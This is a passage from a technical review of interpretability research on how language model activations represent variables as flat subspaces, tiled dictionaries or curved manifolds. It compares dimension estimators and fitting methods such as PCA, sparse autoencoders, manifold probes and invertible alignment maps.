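Aghili and colleagues prove that if a set is the image of p parameters under a Lipschitz map, some linear encoder with 2p + 1 coordinates is enough, however many dimensions the set spans. A curve therefore needs at most three. A trefoil knot needs all three, because any projection of it onto a plane crosses itself, so two linear coordinates can't tell all its points apart. Aghili and colleagues also show that p coordinates are enough within a small neighbourhood of any point where the set is smooth. The 2p + 1 result doesn't provide a method for finding the encoder.

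### A closed curve with many harmonics

The gap between flat and curved descriptions can be as large as you like. Consider a closed curve built from m equal harmonics:

x(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos mθ, sin mθ)/√m.

Every point has length one. If θ is spread evenly, the 2m entries are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/(2m). PCA's average squared error is the sum of the variances it discards, so k components capture a share k/(2m) of the total. With m = 3, the best plane captures only a third of the variance, and an exact flat description needs all six coordinates.

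A curved description needs two coordinates for any m. The curve is a circle bent without cutting or gluing, and Franco and colleagues prove that such bending doesn't change the number of continuous coordinates required. A linear encoder is again enough, because it can keep the first two entries and the decoder can compute the rest with formulas such as cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1.

Bensalah and colleagues build decoders that keep a few linear coefficients and compute later ones from them. In one of their examples, a curve has coefficients a₁ = t, a₂ = 5t³ − 4t, and an a₃ that is a polynomial of degree ten in t. If the decoder can use a₂ as an intermediate result, a₃ simplifies to 5a₁a₂³ − 4a₁a₂. Both versions use one coordinate, so the number of coordinates doesn't measure how complicated the decoder is.

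Physical simulations show the same gap. Hesthaven, Peherstorfer and Unger (2026), in *Nonlinear model reduction for transport-dominated problems*, simulated a bump that slides across a domain without changing shape. Only its position varies, but a linear subspace needed at least 150 dimensions to reproduce the 401 recorded states to the computer's full precision, because representing the bump at new locations requires additional basis vectors.

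A moving sharp edge is even harder to approximate with a flat subspace. Hesthaven and colleagues report a proof that the Kolmogorov width for a travelling step is at least a constant times 1/√n. Using one constant value on each of n equal blocks achieves this rate. In the block containing the edge, the best constant is off by at most 1/2 over a length of 1/n, so the error is at most 1/(2√n). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many dimensions. In some problems dominated by diffusion, by contrast, the error falls exponentially with n, and a flat subspace works very well.

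### What the extra dimensions do

It would be a mistake to conclude that a network with six-dimensional activations on such a curve is wasting four dimensions. When θ changes by a small amount Δ, the point x(θ) moves by Δ times

√((1² + 2² + … + m²)/m) = √((m + 1)(2m + 1)/6).

This speed is 1 for a plain circle and about 2.16 for m = 3. If the vectors have equal length and the noise is equal in every direction, the m = 3 curve separates nearby values about 2.16 times as well as the circle does, but it brings some distant values closer together. Opposite points are 2 apart on the circle and about 1.63 apart on the curve.

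Keeping only the first two entries loses this benefit. They trace a circle of radius 1/√3 (about 0.58), so for the same noise in each entry, the error in reading θ is 1.7 times larger than on the unit circle and 3.7 times larger than with all six entries. The two entries can match the precision of all six only if they have 3.7 times less noise.

The same arithmetic explains why a network would not store 150 character counts along a single ray. The table shows how far apart neighbouring values are when they are evenly spaced and no vector is longer than 1.

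| Arrangement of 150 values | Dimensions used | Distance between neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ray from the origin | 1 | 0.007 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Closed curve with m = 3 | 6 | 0.090 |
| A perpendicular direction for each value | 150 | 1.41 |

Fewer coordinates need not mean fewer bits, either. The interleaved code from the unit square is one number instead of two, but it has as many digits as the two combined. Mathematicians count bits with entropy numbers. The n-th entropy number is the smallest radius at which 2ⁿ balls can cover the set, so it is the best worst-case error possible with an n-bit code. The unit circle and the m = 3 curve both need two continuous coordinates, but they need different numbers of bits. Covering the circle with balls of radius 0.05 takes about 63 balls, or 6 bits. The m = 3 curve is 2.16 times as long and takes about 136, or 8 bits.

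Coordinates and bits are comparable only when the maps are stable. Cohen and colleagues prove that in Euclidean space, 26n coordinates with Lipschitz constant 2 achieve a worst-case error at most three times that of the best n-bit code. Conversely, they prove that if the stable width shrinks like a power of 1/n, the entropy numbers must shrink at least as fast. This second result fails for widths that require only continuity, because a steep enough map can encode any amount of detail in one coordinate.

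### Many sparse features

Nonlinear maps can also save dimensions when storage is entirely linear. Suppose an activation f = Az stores m features, as in the linear representation hypothesis, and at most k of them are non-zero at once. The feature values z are now the data and the activation is the code, so storage acts as a linear encoder and the read-out as a decoder. Garg and colleagues ask how many neurons d are needed to store and read out the features this way. In their answers, O(…) means "at most a constant times" and Ω(…) means "at least a constant times".

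- **Nonlinear read-out.** For some A with d = O(k log(m/k)), a decoder can recover every such z exactly. Among all feature vectors that would produce the observed activation, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.
- **Linear read-out.** If the feature values lie between −1 and 1 and each must come out to within an error ε, then d = O(k² log m) neurons suffice and d = Ω((k²/log k) · log(m/k)) are necessary. The constants depend on ε, and the lower bound assumes ε > √5 · k^(3/2)/√m.

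With either a linear or a nonlinear read-out, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But doubling k, the number of features active together, roughly doubles the number of neurons sufficient for a nonlinear read-out and roughly quadruples it for a linear one.

The construction for linear read-out gives each feature a random direction with entries ±1/√d. If the number of neurons d is large enough, the inner product of any two directions is below ε/k, so k active features disturb a reading by less than ε. With the explicit constants in the proof, about 22,700 neurons are enough for a million features with ten active at a time and ε = 1/2. Doubling the number of features adds only about 1,100 neurons, while allowing twenty to be active raises the total to about 91,000. These figures hold even for the worst combination of features. In typical text some of the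 interference would probably cancel, so a real network may need fewer neurons.

For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains two that interfere with each other by more than ε/k. By a counting argument, one feature must then interfere this much with 2k others. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, so when k of them are active together, the error exceeds ε.

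The same lower bound holds when features are either on or off and the read-out only has to compare a weighted sum with a threshold, as long as k < √m. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't help, since neither changes the order of the weighted sums. A single neuron in the next layer therefore gains essentially nothing from its nonlinearity. The saving requires a decoder that does more computation, and Garg and colleagues leave open how much a two-layer network could save.

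### Estimating dimension from activations

With real activations, nobody knows the curve, so researchers have to estimate its dimension from a sample. Many methods for estimating intrinsic dimension use distances between neighbours. The simplest is the two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN), which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each point, it computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

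Suppose the points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional patch. Given the distance r₂ to a point's second-nearest neighbour, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of that radius. A ball of radius r₂/t has t^(−d) of the volume, so the ratio of r₂ to the nearest neighbour's distance exceeds t with probability t^(−d). Half the ratios exceed 2 on a line, but only 1.6 per cent do in six dimensions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes how to estimate d by plotting the logarithm of the share of ratios above t against log t and fitting a straight line through the origin. The slope of the line is an estimate of −d.

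Levina and Bickel's older method uses the distances to k neighbours instead of two. This averages out some of the randomness, but according to *Curvature Enhanced Data Augmentation for Regression* (2025), it can be biased if k is too small or too large.

Small samples make the dimension estimates too low because many points lie near the edge of the data and have neighbours on only one side. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* therefore treats its TwoNN values as lower bounds. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) also reports that TwoNN and a related method, GriDE, systematically underestimated the dimension in tests on spheres of known dimension.

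Noise raises estimates of intrinsic dimension. When the same paper added random noise to points on a ten-dimensional sphere, every method's estimate rose. The effect can be large in a network's high-dimensional activation space. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 1,000 entries puts two noisy copies of the same point about 0.45 apart, while neighbouring samples among a thousand evenly spaced on a unit circle are only 0.006 apart. A point's nearest neighbours then depend almost entirely on the noise, so TwoNN mostly measures the dimension of the noise.

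Collecting more data makes this worse, because it brings neighbours on the circle closer together while the noise stays the same. Wider neighbourhoods reduce the influence of noise, but the curve bends more within them, so the assumption of a flat patch fails. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) calls this the noise–curvature dilemma and finds that, as noise increases, estimates deteriorate faster on strongly curved manifolds. Clusters also distort the estimates. The weekday activations form seven clusters, so a point's nearest neighbours would usually belong to the same day, and TwoNN would measure the scatter within a day instead of the ring.

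Even a perfect estimate of intrinsic dimension can be lower than the number of coordinates a description needs. For example, a circle has intrinsic dimension 1 but needs two continuous coordinates.

The participation ratio is closer to a measure of span dimension. It uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the principal components:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If n components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is n, so it is 2 for the circle and 6 for the closed curve with m = 3. For the one-turn helix it is only 2.1, because the third component has little variance.

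Noise raises the participation ratio, and small samples lower it. If you add noise with variance 0.001 in each of 1,000 dimensions to the unit circle, the total noise variance equals the circle's own, and the ratio rises from 2 to about 8. The noise alone has a true ratio of 1,000, but a sample of 100 points gives about 91. A difference between two layers may therefore reflect only their noise levels or sample sizes.

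## How are flat, piecewise flat and curved descriptions fitted?

An estimate of dimension indicates how many coordinates to look for, but not how to compute them. To compute them, researchers fit an encoder, a decoder or both. The methods differ in their input, the quantity they minimise, how many parameters they fit, and how much the researcher must know about the variable in advance. Most of the examples below use the weekday ring in a residual stream with 4,096 entries, the width of Llama-3.1-8B.

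### Flat subspaces

PCA needs only unlabelled activations. It finds the mean and k directions that minimise the average squared reconstruction error, a problem with an exact solution. PCA can also be fitted to the average activation for each value, as in the study of Haiku's character counts, which requires labels but not their order.

How many directions to keep is partly a matter of judgement. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used a shuffling test to choose the number. They studied two-digit arithmetic in three language models and averaged the activations for each value of a concept, such as the units digit of a sum. They kept a direction only if the averages varied along it more than they did in 99 per cent of 1,000 repeats with shuffled labels. The subspaces they later tested had a median of nine dimensions.

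PCA takes no account of what the network does with a direction. Distributed alignment search does, because it chooses a subspace by transplantation. Let the k columns of Q be perpendicular unit directions. The method replaces the base activation with

x_new = x_base + QQᵀ(x_donor − x_base),

which copies the donor's coordinates in the subspace and keeps everything else from the base. Training adjusts Q to make the answer that the hypothesised algorithm predicts, such as "Saturday" in the earlier example, more probable across many pairs of prompts, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

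In theory the method learns a full rotation of the activation space, but only the first k directions affect the result. The implementation in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore learns only those directions, which takes 8,192 numbers for a plane (k = 2). The researcher usually has to try several values of k. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes an alternative in which training also learns a mask that switches each coordinate on or off.

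Alignment search needs the right answer for every pair, so its targets contain knowledge of the calendar even though it needs no ordered list of weekdays. It still finds only a flat subspace, and a plane that works for the weekday could contain a ring, seven scattered points or any other arrangement.

### Sparse autoencoders: spanning or tiling

A sparse autoencoder is trained on unlabelled activations, often hundreds of millions. For each activation x, it computes coefficients z = ReLU(xW), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and reconstructs the activation as zD. Each row of D is an atom, a direction of length one. Training adjusts W and D to minimise the squared error while keeping most coefficients at zero. Each set of active atoms can only reconstruct points on a flat piece of the space, but different inputs activate different sets, so the reconstructions can approximate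 a curve with flat pieces.

The dictionary could represent the weekday ring in two ways. The first uses four atoms, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, to reconstruct every point in the ring's plane. It needs four because the coefficients can't be negative. The second gives each day its own atom. These seven atoms reproduce the seven averages exactly with only one active at a time, which is sparser, but a point on the ring halfway between two days is 0.43 of the radius away from anything a single atom can produce. Reducing that error to 0.05 of the radius, still with one atom active at a time, would take 63 atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that for features of two or more dimensions, the number of single-direction atoms needed for a given error grows exponentially with the dimension.

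Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) define this contrast formally in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They model an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds. An autoencoder captures a manifold if one fixed group of atoms, roughly as many as the dimension of the manifold's span, reconstructs every point on it to within a set error. It tiles the manifold if each atom responds only to a limited region. Tiling can take the form of shattering, where distant regions share almost no atoms (for example, one atom per weekday), or dilution, where many redundant atoms overlap but no small group of them accounts for the whole manifold.

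They also prove that an ideal sparse encoder with a low reconstruction error captures the manifold if k atoms span the manifold's subspace exactly and no two atoms in the dictionary have a cosine similarity above μ, where μ < 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 1/3 for a plane and 1/11 for a six-dimensional subspace. Seven atoms spaced evenly around a ring exceed it, since neighbours have a similarity of 0.62. The theorem therefore applies to dictionaries that contain a spanning group and little tiling, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a dictionary.

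To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. They trained dictionaries of 512 atoms with different limits on how many could be active at once. The dictionaries captured the manifolds best with about four active atoms. Using fewer shattered the manifolds, and using more diluted them.

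They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens, and analysed those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For each known manifold, they added atoms one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Accuracy levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the manifold's span dimension, which puts these autoencoders in the diluted regime. On the manifold of years, most dictionaries had some atoms that responded to the final digit, and so were active for every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. For weekdays, different atoms dominated near different days. The ten overlapping character-count features in Haiku look like another case of tiling.

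A dictionary can therefore have low reconstruction error even when no single atom shows the shape. Recovering the shape requires working out which atoms belong together. Engels and colleagues had grouped atoms by the similarity of their directions, but atoms that belong together can be perpendicular if they span a plane, or point in opposite directions if they lie on opposite sides of a ring. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the pattern of which atoms are active. They fitted an Ising model, in which each pair of atoms i and j has a coupling Jᵢⱼ. After allowing for how often each atom is active and for the influence of all the other atoms, the coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. Capture produces mostly positive couplings within a group, shattering produces strong negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture.

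In a small test on colours, weekdays and temperature, with only three atoms per concept, these couplings and a simpler measure of joint activation separated the three groups most clearly, while the similarity of directions failed to separate them. Applied without labels, the Ising method recovered temperature, colours and political bias, and found an unknown group that tracked measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues regard such grouping as a workaround, because atoms that respond to several concepts blur the couplings.

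### When tiling crowds out rare features

Atoms that tile a common manifold are not available for anything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask when this would stop a larger dictionary from finding rarer features. Their model has three ingredients:

- The i-th most common feature is present in a share pᵢ of activations, and pᵢ falls in proportion to i^−(1+α). A larger α means that rare features are rarer.
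- With nᵢ atoms assigned to it, a feature adds a loss of nᵢ^−β whenever it is present. A small β means that extra atoms keep helping a little for a long time.
- Training distributes N atoms so as to minimise the total expected loss, the sum of pᵢ·nᵢ^−β.

At the best allocation, an extra atom helps equally whichever feature receives it, so pᵢ·nᵢ^−(β+1) is the same for all features and nᵢ is proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)). If β is larger than α, the number of features that receive at least one atom grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the most common features receive a fixed share of the atoms however large the dictionary is, and the number of features with at least one atom grows only like N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a tenfold increase in atoms gives about 6.8 times as many such features.

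A single manifold can cause a dictionary to find far fewer features than it has atoms. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with a small β and all the others were either on or off, a dictionary of 100 million atoms found only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in practice depends on α and β, which Michaud and colleagues do not know for real networks. They trained small autoencoders on artificial shapes. On a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept falling as they added dozens of atoms. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders did not tile, and the loss levelled off early. The weekday activations in GPT-2 do vary in radius, which is somewhat reassuring. The Llama results show that tiling occurs in a real model, but not that it keeps any rare features out of the dictionary. They also conflict with the allocation model's assumption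 that each atom serves only one feature.

### Blocks and mixtures

One remedy is to build the dictionary from small subspaces instead of single directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) trains block-sparse featurizers, which divide the atoms into blocks of b directions. For each activation, the encoder computes b coordinates per block. In two of the three designs, it keeps only the k blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest, and the decoder adds up their contributions. The featurizers are still trained to reconstruct unlabelled activations. Because selection depends only on length, coordinates within an active block can be positive or negative, and a block of two directions can represent a whole ring.

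Three designs from one family were tested on artificial sums of known manifolds. The block that best matched each manifold accounted for 93 to 97 per cent of its variance on average, compared with 53 per cent for a standard sparse autoencoder. This test favours the method, which assumes that data are sums of this kind. The results on real networks come from vision models. Researchers had long known that the image classifier InceptionV1 has separate neurons that respond to curves at different angles. A single block with 16 dimensions covered every angle. Its activations formed a closed curve, with 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance in the first three harmonics, so it is an example from a real network of the many-harmonic curve described in the previous section.

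Mixtures of factor analysers divide the space into regions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model each activation as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are R directions of local variation, and z holds R coordinates. Each region is thus a blurred patch of an affine subspace. The training objective is likelihood, meaning that the centres, directions, noise level and region weights should make the observed activations as probable as possible. The encoder computes the probability that each region produced an activation and its coordinates within the region.

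Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each with ten directions (R = 10), to two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each fit used 100 million unlabelled activations. Some regions were narrow, such as one centred on the word "National", and others covered broad themes such as films. Larger mixtures had more narrow regions, especially in Gemma. Neighbouring regions tended to have related meanings, so broad concepts were often tiled here too, with ten directions per tile instead of one.

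In a mixture model, each activation comes from one region. If an activation is the sum of a weekday and a colour, it lies in neither the weekday's region nor the colour's, and a weighted average of the two doesn't reach it. On their artificial sums, Fel and colleagues found that mixtures recovered 38 per cent of each manifold's variance. Adding the regions' contributions raised this to 88 per cent, so the mixture had found reasonable subspaces, but averaging was a poor way to combine them.

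### Splitting an activation along the tangent space

Dictionaries and mixtures fit many flat pieces at once, but one can also study just the flat piece around a single activation. This piece is the tangent space, which contains the directions in which the activation can move slightly without leaving the manifold. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) use it in *How to Track Your Tangent Space* to separate the linear and curved parts of an activation.

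Suppose a linear concept contributes a·c to an activation, where c is a direction and a is a positive strength. Changing the strength moves the activation along c, so both c and the contribution a·c lie in the tangent space. Now suppose a ring centred on zero contributes r(cos θ, sin θ). Changing the angle moves the activation along (−sin θ, cos θ), which is perpendicular to the contribution. Projecting an activation onto its own tangent space therefore keeps the linear concepts and leaves the ring's contribution in the remainder, called the normal part.

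Mackey and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a list of eight values. The network stored the numbers on two circles and the values along straight directions. Keeping only the tangent part barely harmed reproduction but reduced addition to chance, while keeping only the normal part preserved addition but badly damaged reproduction.

The method needs no labels, but it needs an estimate of the tangent space. The version that worked takes nearby tokens in the network's input space and uses the network's derivatives to compute how moving towards them would shift the later activation. Applying PCA to an activation's nearest neighbours at the same layer gave a much noisier estimate.

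Results on language models were mixed. The researchers used a linear readout that ranks the words an activation makes more likely, and checked how highly it ranked the expected words in six sets of prompts. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part ranked them higher than the full activation did on five sets and equally on the sixth. But on arithmetic, the normal part did better than the full activation in OLMo-2 7B, and each part alone did worse than the full activation in LLaMA-3.2 3B. This fits the idea that arithmetic uses curved structures, but a linear readout may favour linear concepts.

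Mackey and colleagues call the projection a heuristic, and the ring shows why. If the ring's radius can vary, moving outwards is also a tangent direction, so the ring's whole contribution lies in the tangent space. The test would then classify GPT-2's cone-like weekday activations as linear. The test detects whether a contribution can grow or shrink along its own direction, which is only one of the meanings of "linear".

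### Curves through labelled values

Fitting a curve is straightforward if the researcher knows which value of the variable each activation has. For weekdays, Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations for each day and joined the seven averages with a periodic cubic spline. Each of the 4,096 entries gets its own cubic polynomial between each pair of neighbouring days, and the pieces must agree in value, slope and second derivative where they meet. Seven cubics have 28 coefficients per entry, and the 21 matching conditions leave seven free. The averages determine those seven, so the whole curve depends on 7 × 4,096 = 28,672 numbers.

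The curve passes through every average exactly. Wurgaft and colleagues also used exact splines, with no penalty for bending. Theirs were periodic or open for single variables, and for some other tasks they used thin-plate splines, which fit a surface. A spline would fit seven random points just as well, so a better check of the shape is to leave out one day's average and see whether the curve through the other six passes near it. A spline is also only a decoder, so to encode a new activation, one has to find the nearest point on the curve or already know the day.

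Kumar and colleagues restrict the curve to a named shape. They describe each value v by a few fixed functions and fit a linear map from these to the activation subspace. For a circle of period T, the functions are cos(2πv/T) and sin(2πv/T). An open helix adds v itself. A "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with v, also adds v cos(2πv/T) and v sin(2πv/T). To compare shapes, they average the probability of the data over all possible linear maps, which automatically penalises flexibility that isn't needed to fit the data. They accept a shape only if this average is more than about 150 times the average for a cubic polynomial.

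In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the winning shape was a ribbon or a torus (the product of two circles). Many of these shapes probably belonged to another concept. In 23 × 17, for example, the product of the units digits is 21, which determines the final digit of the answer, so a shape found for the final digit may come from the representation of 21. When Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of such related concepts, the evidence for the shape increased in 19 per cent of 1,330 cases. They classed the other 81 per cent as inherited from related concepts. This classification depends on their list of related concepts, and they describe the method as a way to test named shapes, not to discover new ones.

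Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, needs labels but no named shape. An ordinary linear probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year. Modell's Manifold Probe searches for targets that linear probes can predict well, in two stages:

1. Find a smooth function f of the value z, and a linear readout w·x + b, that agree as closely as possible. To rule out trivial answers, f must have mean zero and variance one. The objective also includes a penalty on large readout weights and a penalty on bending, the integral of f″(z)². Repeat this for further functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
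2. For each function fₖ, use linear regression to find the direction uₖ along which activations change when fₖ changes. The curve is then u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + ….

If the weekdays formed an ideal ring, the two functions would be the cosine and sine of the day's angle. It matters to keep the stages separate because the direction used to read a feature can differ from the one used to store it, as with the "cat" and "happy" features in the first section. The fit has an exact solution when the penalties are fixed.

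Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the United States. At layer 16, the most predictable function of time was close to the year itself, but the probe also found several others. After a rotation that made them easier to interpret, five functions roughly separated the decades, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.44 on new examples. The functions for places singled out many individual states. Adding points from the fitted time curve to an activation shifted the release years the model gave.

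The theory behind the probe assumes that the value is independent of everything else in the activation. But titles and genres change over the decades, so the fitted curve may partly represent style rather than date. Modell also warns that large models may require tens of thousands of labelled examples.

### Curved fits without labels

Kernel PCA applies ordinary PCA to nonlinear functions of the activations. It uses a kernel, a formula for how similar two activations are, so it doesn't have to compute these functions explicitly. Each coordinate of a new activation is a weighted sum of its similarities to all the training activations, so the number of weights grows with the sample. The choice of kernel controls how flexible the fit is. If the kernel treats only nearly identical activations as similar, every training point gets its own direction. Kernel PCA provides only an encoder. Most points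 in the space of nonlinear functions correspond to no activation, so mapping back to activations requires an approximation. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses this kind of kernel space for steering.

A general autoencoder learns an encoder and a decoder, also without labels. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) uses the set of points that such a decoder can produce as its estimate of the activation manifold. The coordinates the encoder assigns are arbitrary, because a flexible decoder can undo any reversible stretching, bending or mixing of them and give the same reconstructions. The researcher still needs labels after training to learn which coordinate, if any, stands for the weekday.

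In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) clustered activations without using labels or choosing a shape in advance. For each layer, they took activations at 100,000 token positions and reduced them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then used HDBSCAN to find dense clusters of at least 50 points, leaving the remaining points unassigned. They also gave each activation a degree of membership in each cluster.

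Specht and colleagues treat the clusters as concept manifolds and use them to compare layers and models. Two layers align well if pairs of tokens that share clusters in one layer also share clusters in the other. Across nine models, neighbouring layers stood out more clearly with this measure than with PCA or two standard similarity measures. Qwen models of different sizes aligned strongly with each other, while models from different families aligned weakly.

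The method describes curves less completely. In the median layer, 45 per cent of activations were in clusters, and the share fell from about 65 per cent in early layers to 40 per cent in later ones. Clusters can have any shape, but an activation's cluster doesn't show where it lies along a curve, and the method has no decoder. If the seven weekdays formed seven clusters, the method would find them but would not show that they lie in a ring.

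### Invertible networks

The most flexible option replaces the rotation in alignment search with a learned invertible function A, which can be nonlinear. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it, the researcher computes A(x) for the base and the donor, copies the coordinates that represent the chosen variable from the donor to the base, and applies the inverse of A to get back to an activation. Training again uses interventions with known correct outcomes.

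An invertible residual network is one way to build A. Each of its blocks computes y = x + g(x), where g is a small neural network with a Lipschitz constant below 1. We can recover x from y by starting with a guess and repeatedly replacing it with y − g(guess). Each step multiplies the error by at most that constant, so the guesses converge to the only x that produces y.

Because A keeps all 4,096 coordinates, it reconstructs every activation perfectly, even before training. Reconstruction error therefore can't be used to detect a bad fit. All the evidence has to come from interventions, and maps like A can pass those tests even when the hypothesis is surprisingly bad.

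### Parameter counts for one ring

The table shows how many numbers each method would fit or store to describe the weekday in 4,096-dimensional activations. The sizes of the neural networks and the kernel sample are illustrative.

| Method | Numbers | What it needs to know about the weekday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment search, plane | 8,192 | correct answer after each transplantation |
| One block of two directions | 8,192 | nothing |
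| PCA, plane with mean | 12,288 | nothing |
| Circle with known angles | 12,288 | values, order and spacing |
| Manifold Probe, two functions, seven spline coefficients each | 20,494 | values, order and spacing |
| Periodic spline through seven averages | 28,672 | values and order |
| Sparse autoencoder, four spanning atoms | 32,768 | nothing |
| Sparse autoencoder, seven tiling atoms | 57,344 | nothing |
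| Mixture, seven regions with R = 10 | 319,495 | nothing |
| Kernel PCA, two coordinates, 1,000 activations | 4.1 million | nothing |
| Autoencoder, two coordinates, one hidden layer of 512 units on each side | 4.2 million | nothing |
| Invertible network, ten blocks with 4,096 hidden units | 336 million | correct answer after each transplantation |

The counts in the block, sparse autoencoder and mixture rows include only the parts that describe the weekday. A full dictionary of 32,768 atoms contains about 268 million numbers, and someone has to find the relevant atoms afterwards, usually with labels. Specht and colleagues' method has no fixed count because UMAP stores 50 coordinates for each of the 100,000 activations.

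A curved description can be as small as a flat one. A circle fitted with known angles takes exactly as many parameters as PCA's plane, because the labels supply the angle that an encoder would otherwise have to compute. The methods with large parameter counts are those that have to learn the shape, the coordinates or both. The counts alone don't determine how heavily to penalize a method for each parameter.

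Only the circle, the Manifold Probe and the spline require ordered labels. The order of weekdays is obvious, but a researcher who assumes the wrong order will still get a smooth curve through the averages. Gupta and colleagues checked the order by finding the shortest closed route through the seven averages. This route followed the calendar for every curve they fitted. Seven points have 360 possible closed routes, so randomly arranged averages would rarely pass this check.

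## Why can a powerful nonlinear map fit almost any hypothesis?

A flexible invertible map can make a network appear to follow an algorithm it doesn't use, and sometimes one it can't carry out. An earlier version of this problem arose with probes.

### What an unrestricted probe can recover

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way to measure information. Let T be a property such as a word's part of speech, and let R be the activation. The information that R carries about T is

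I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the part of speech and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the activation. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average prediction loss is never below it. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex it is.

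We can tell how much information about grammar the activations contain without training a probe. They can't contain more than the sentence does, because the sentence determines them. If no two sentences produce the same activations, they can't contain less either, because they also determine the sentence. This assumption is mild, since there are countably many possible sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact match is very unlikely. A perfect probe could recover the sentence from the activations and then parse it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from such a probe, but nothing about the representation.

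Real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues trained deep probes on BERT, an early language model from Google, in eleven languages. They compared it with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activations can't carry less information about part of speech than a vector that depends only on the word. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages, because the probes had to learn from limited data. The measurements therefore partly reflect how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues argued that the field should define ease of extraction properly, although they did not attempt it themselves. (The next section covers control tasks and description length, which address this.)

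### Why interventions don't remove the problem

When the alignment map is restricted, transplantation seems safer than probing because the network has to act on the transplanted coordinates. A probe that parses sentences by itself has no effect on what the network does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this protection disappears if the alignment map can be any invertible function.

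Here φ denotes the map called A in the previous section. After the researcher transplants some of the coordinates that φ produces, the inverse map φ⁻¹ turns the result back into an activation. The network does all the computation after that, but φ⁻¹ determines the activation it starts from.

The theorem states that any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network in this way, under five assumptions:

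1. The possible inputs form a countable list, as all finite strings of text do.
2. Different inputs leave different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that makes the network give that answer, with no ties.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate per layer to spare.
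5. The network solves the task.

None of these conditions is very hard for a language model to meet. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding, because two inputs could produce the same activations only if a randomly drawn weight took one exact value. The third can fail because some models cannot rank certain tokens first, but this seems rare in practice.

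The weekday task shows how the proof works. We can number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and choose a map that gives each day's activation two coordinates, both equal to its number. Tuesday becomes (1, 1) and Friday becomes (4, 4), so either coordinate alone identifies the day. Copying the first coordinate from Friday into Tuesday gives (4, 1), which isn't the code of any day. There are 42 such mixed codes, and each identifies both the donor and the base.

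Suppose the hypothesis is that the network stores the starting day and then adds two. The predicted answer for (4, 1) is Sunday. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network answer "Sunday", and because the network is continuous, so do all activations close enough to it. We can pick an unused one and define φ⁻¹ to send (4, 1) there. We then do the same for the other 41 codes. φ⁻¹ sends the seven original codes back to their original activations, where the network already gives the right answer.

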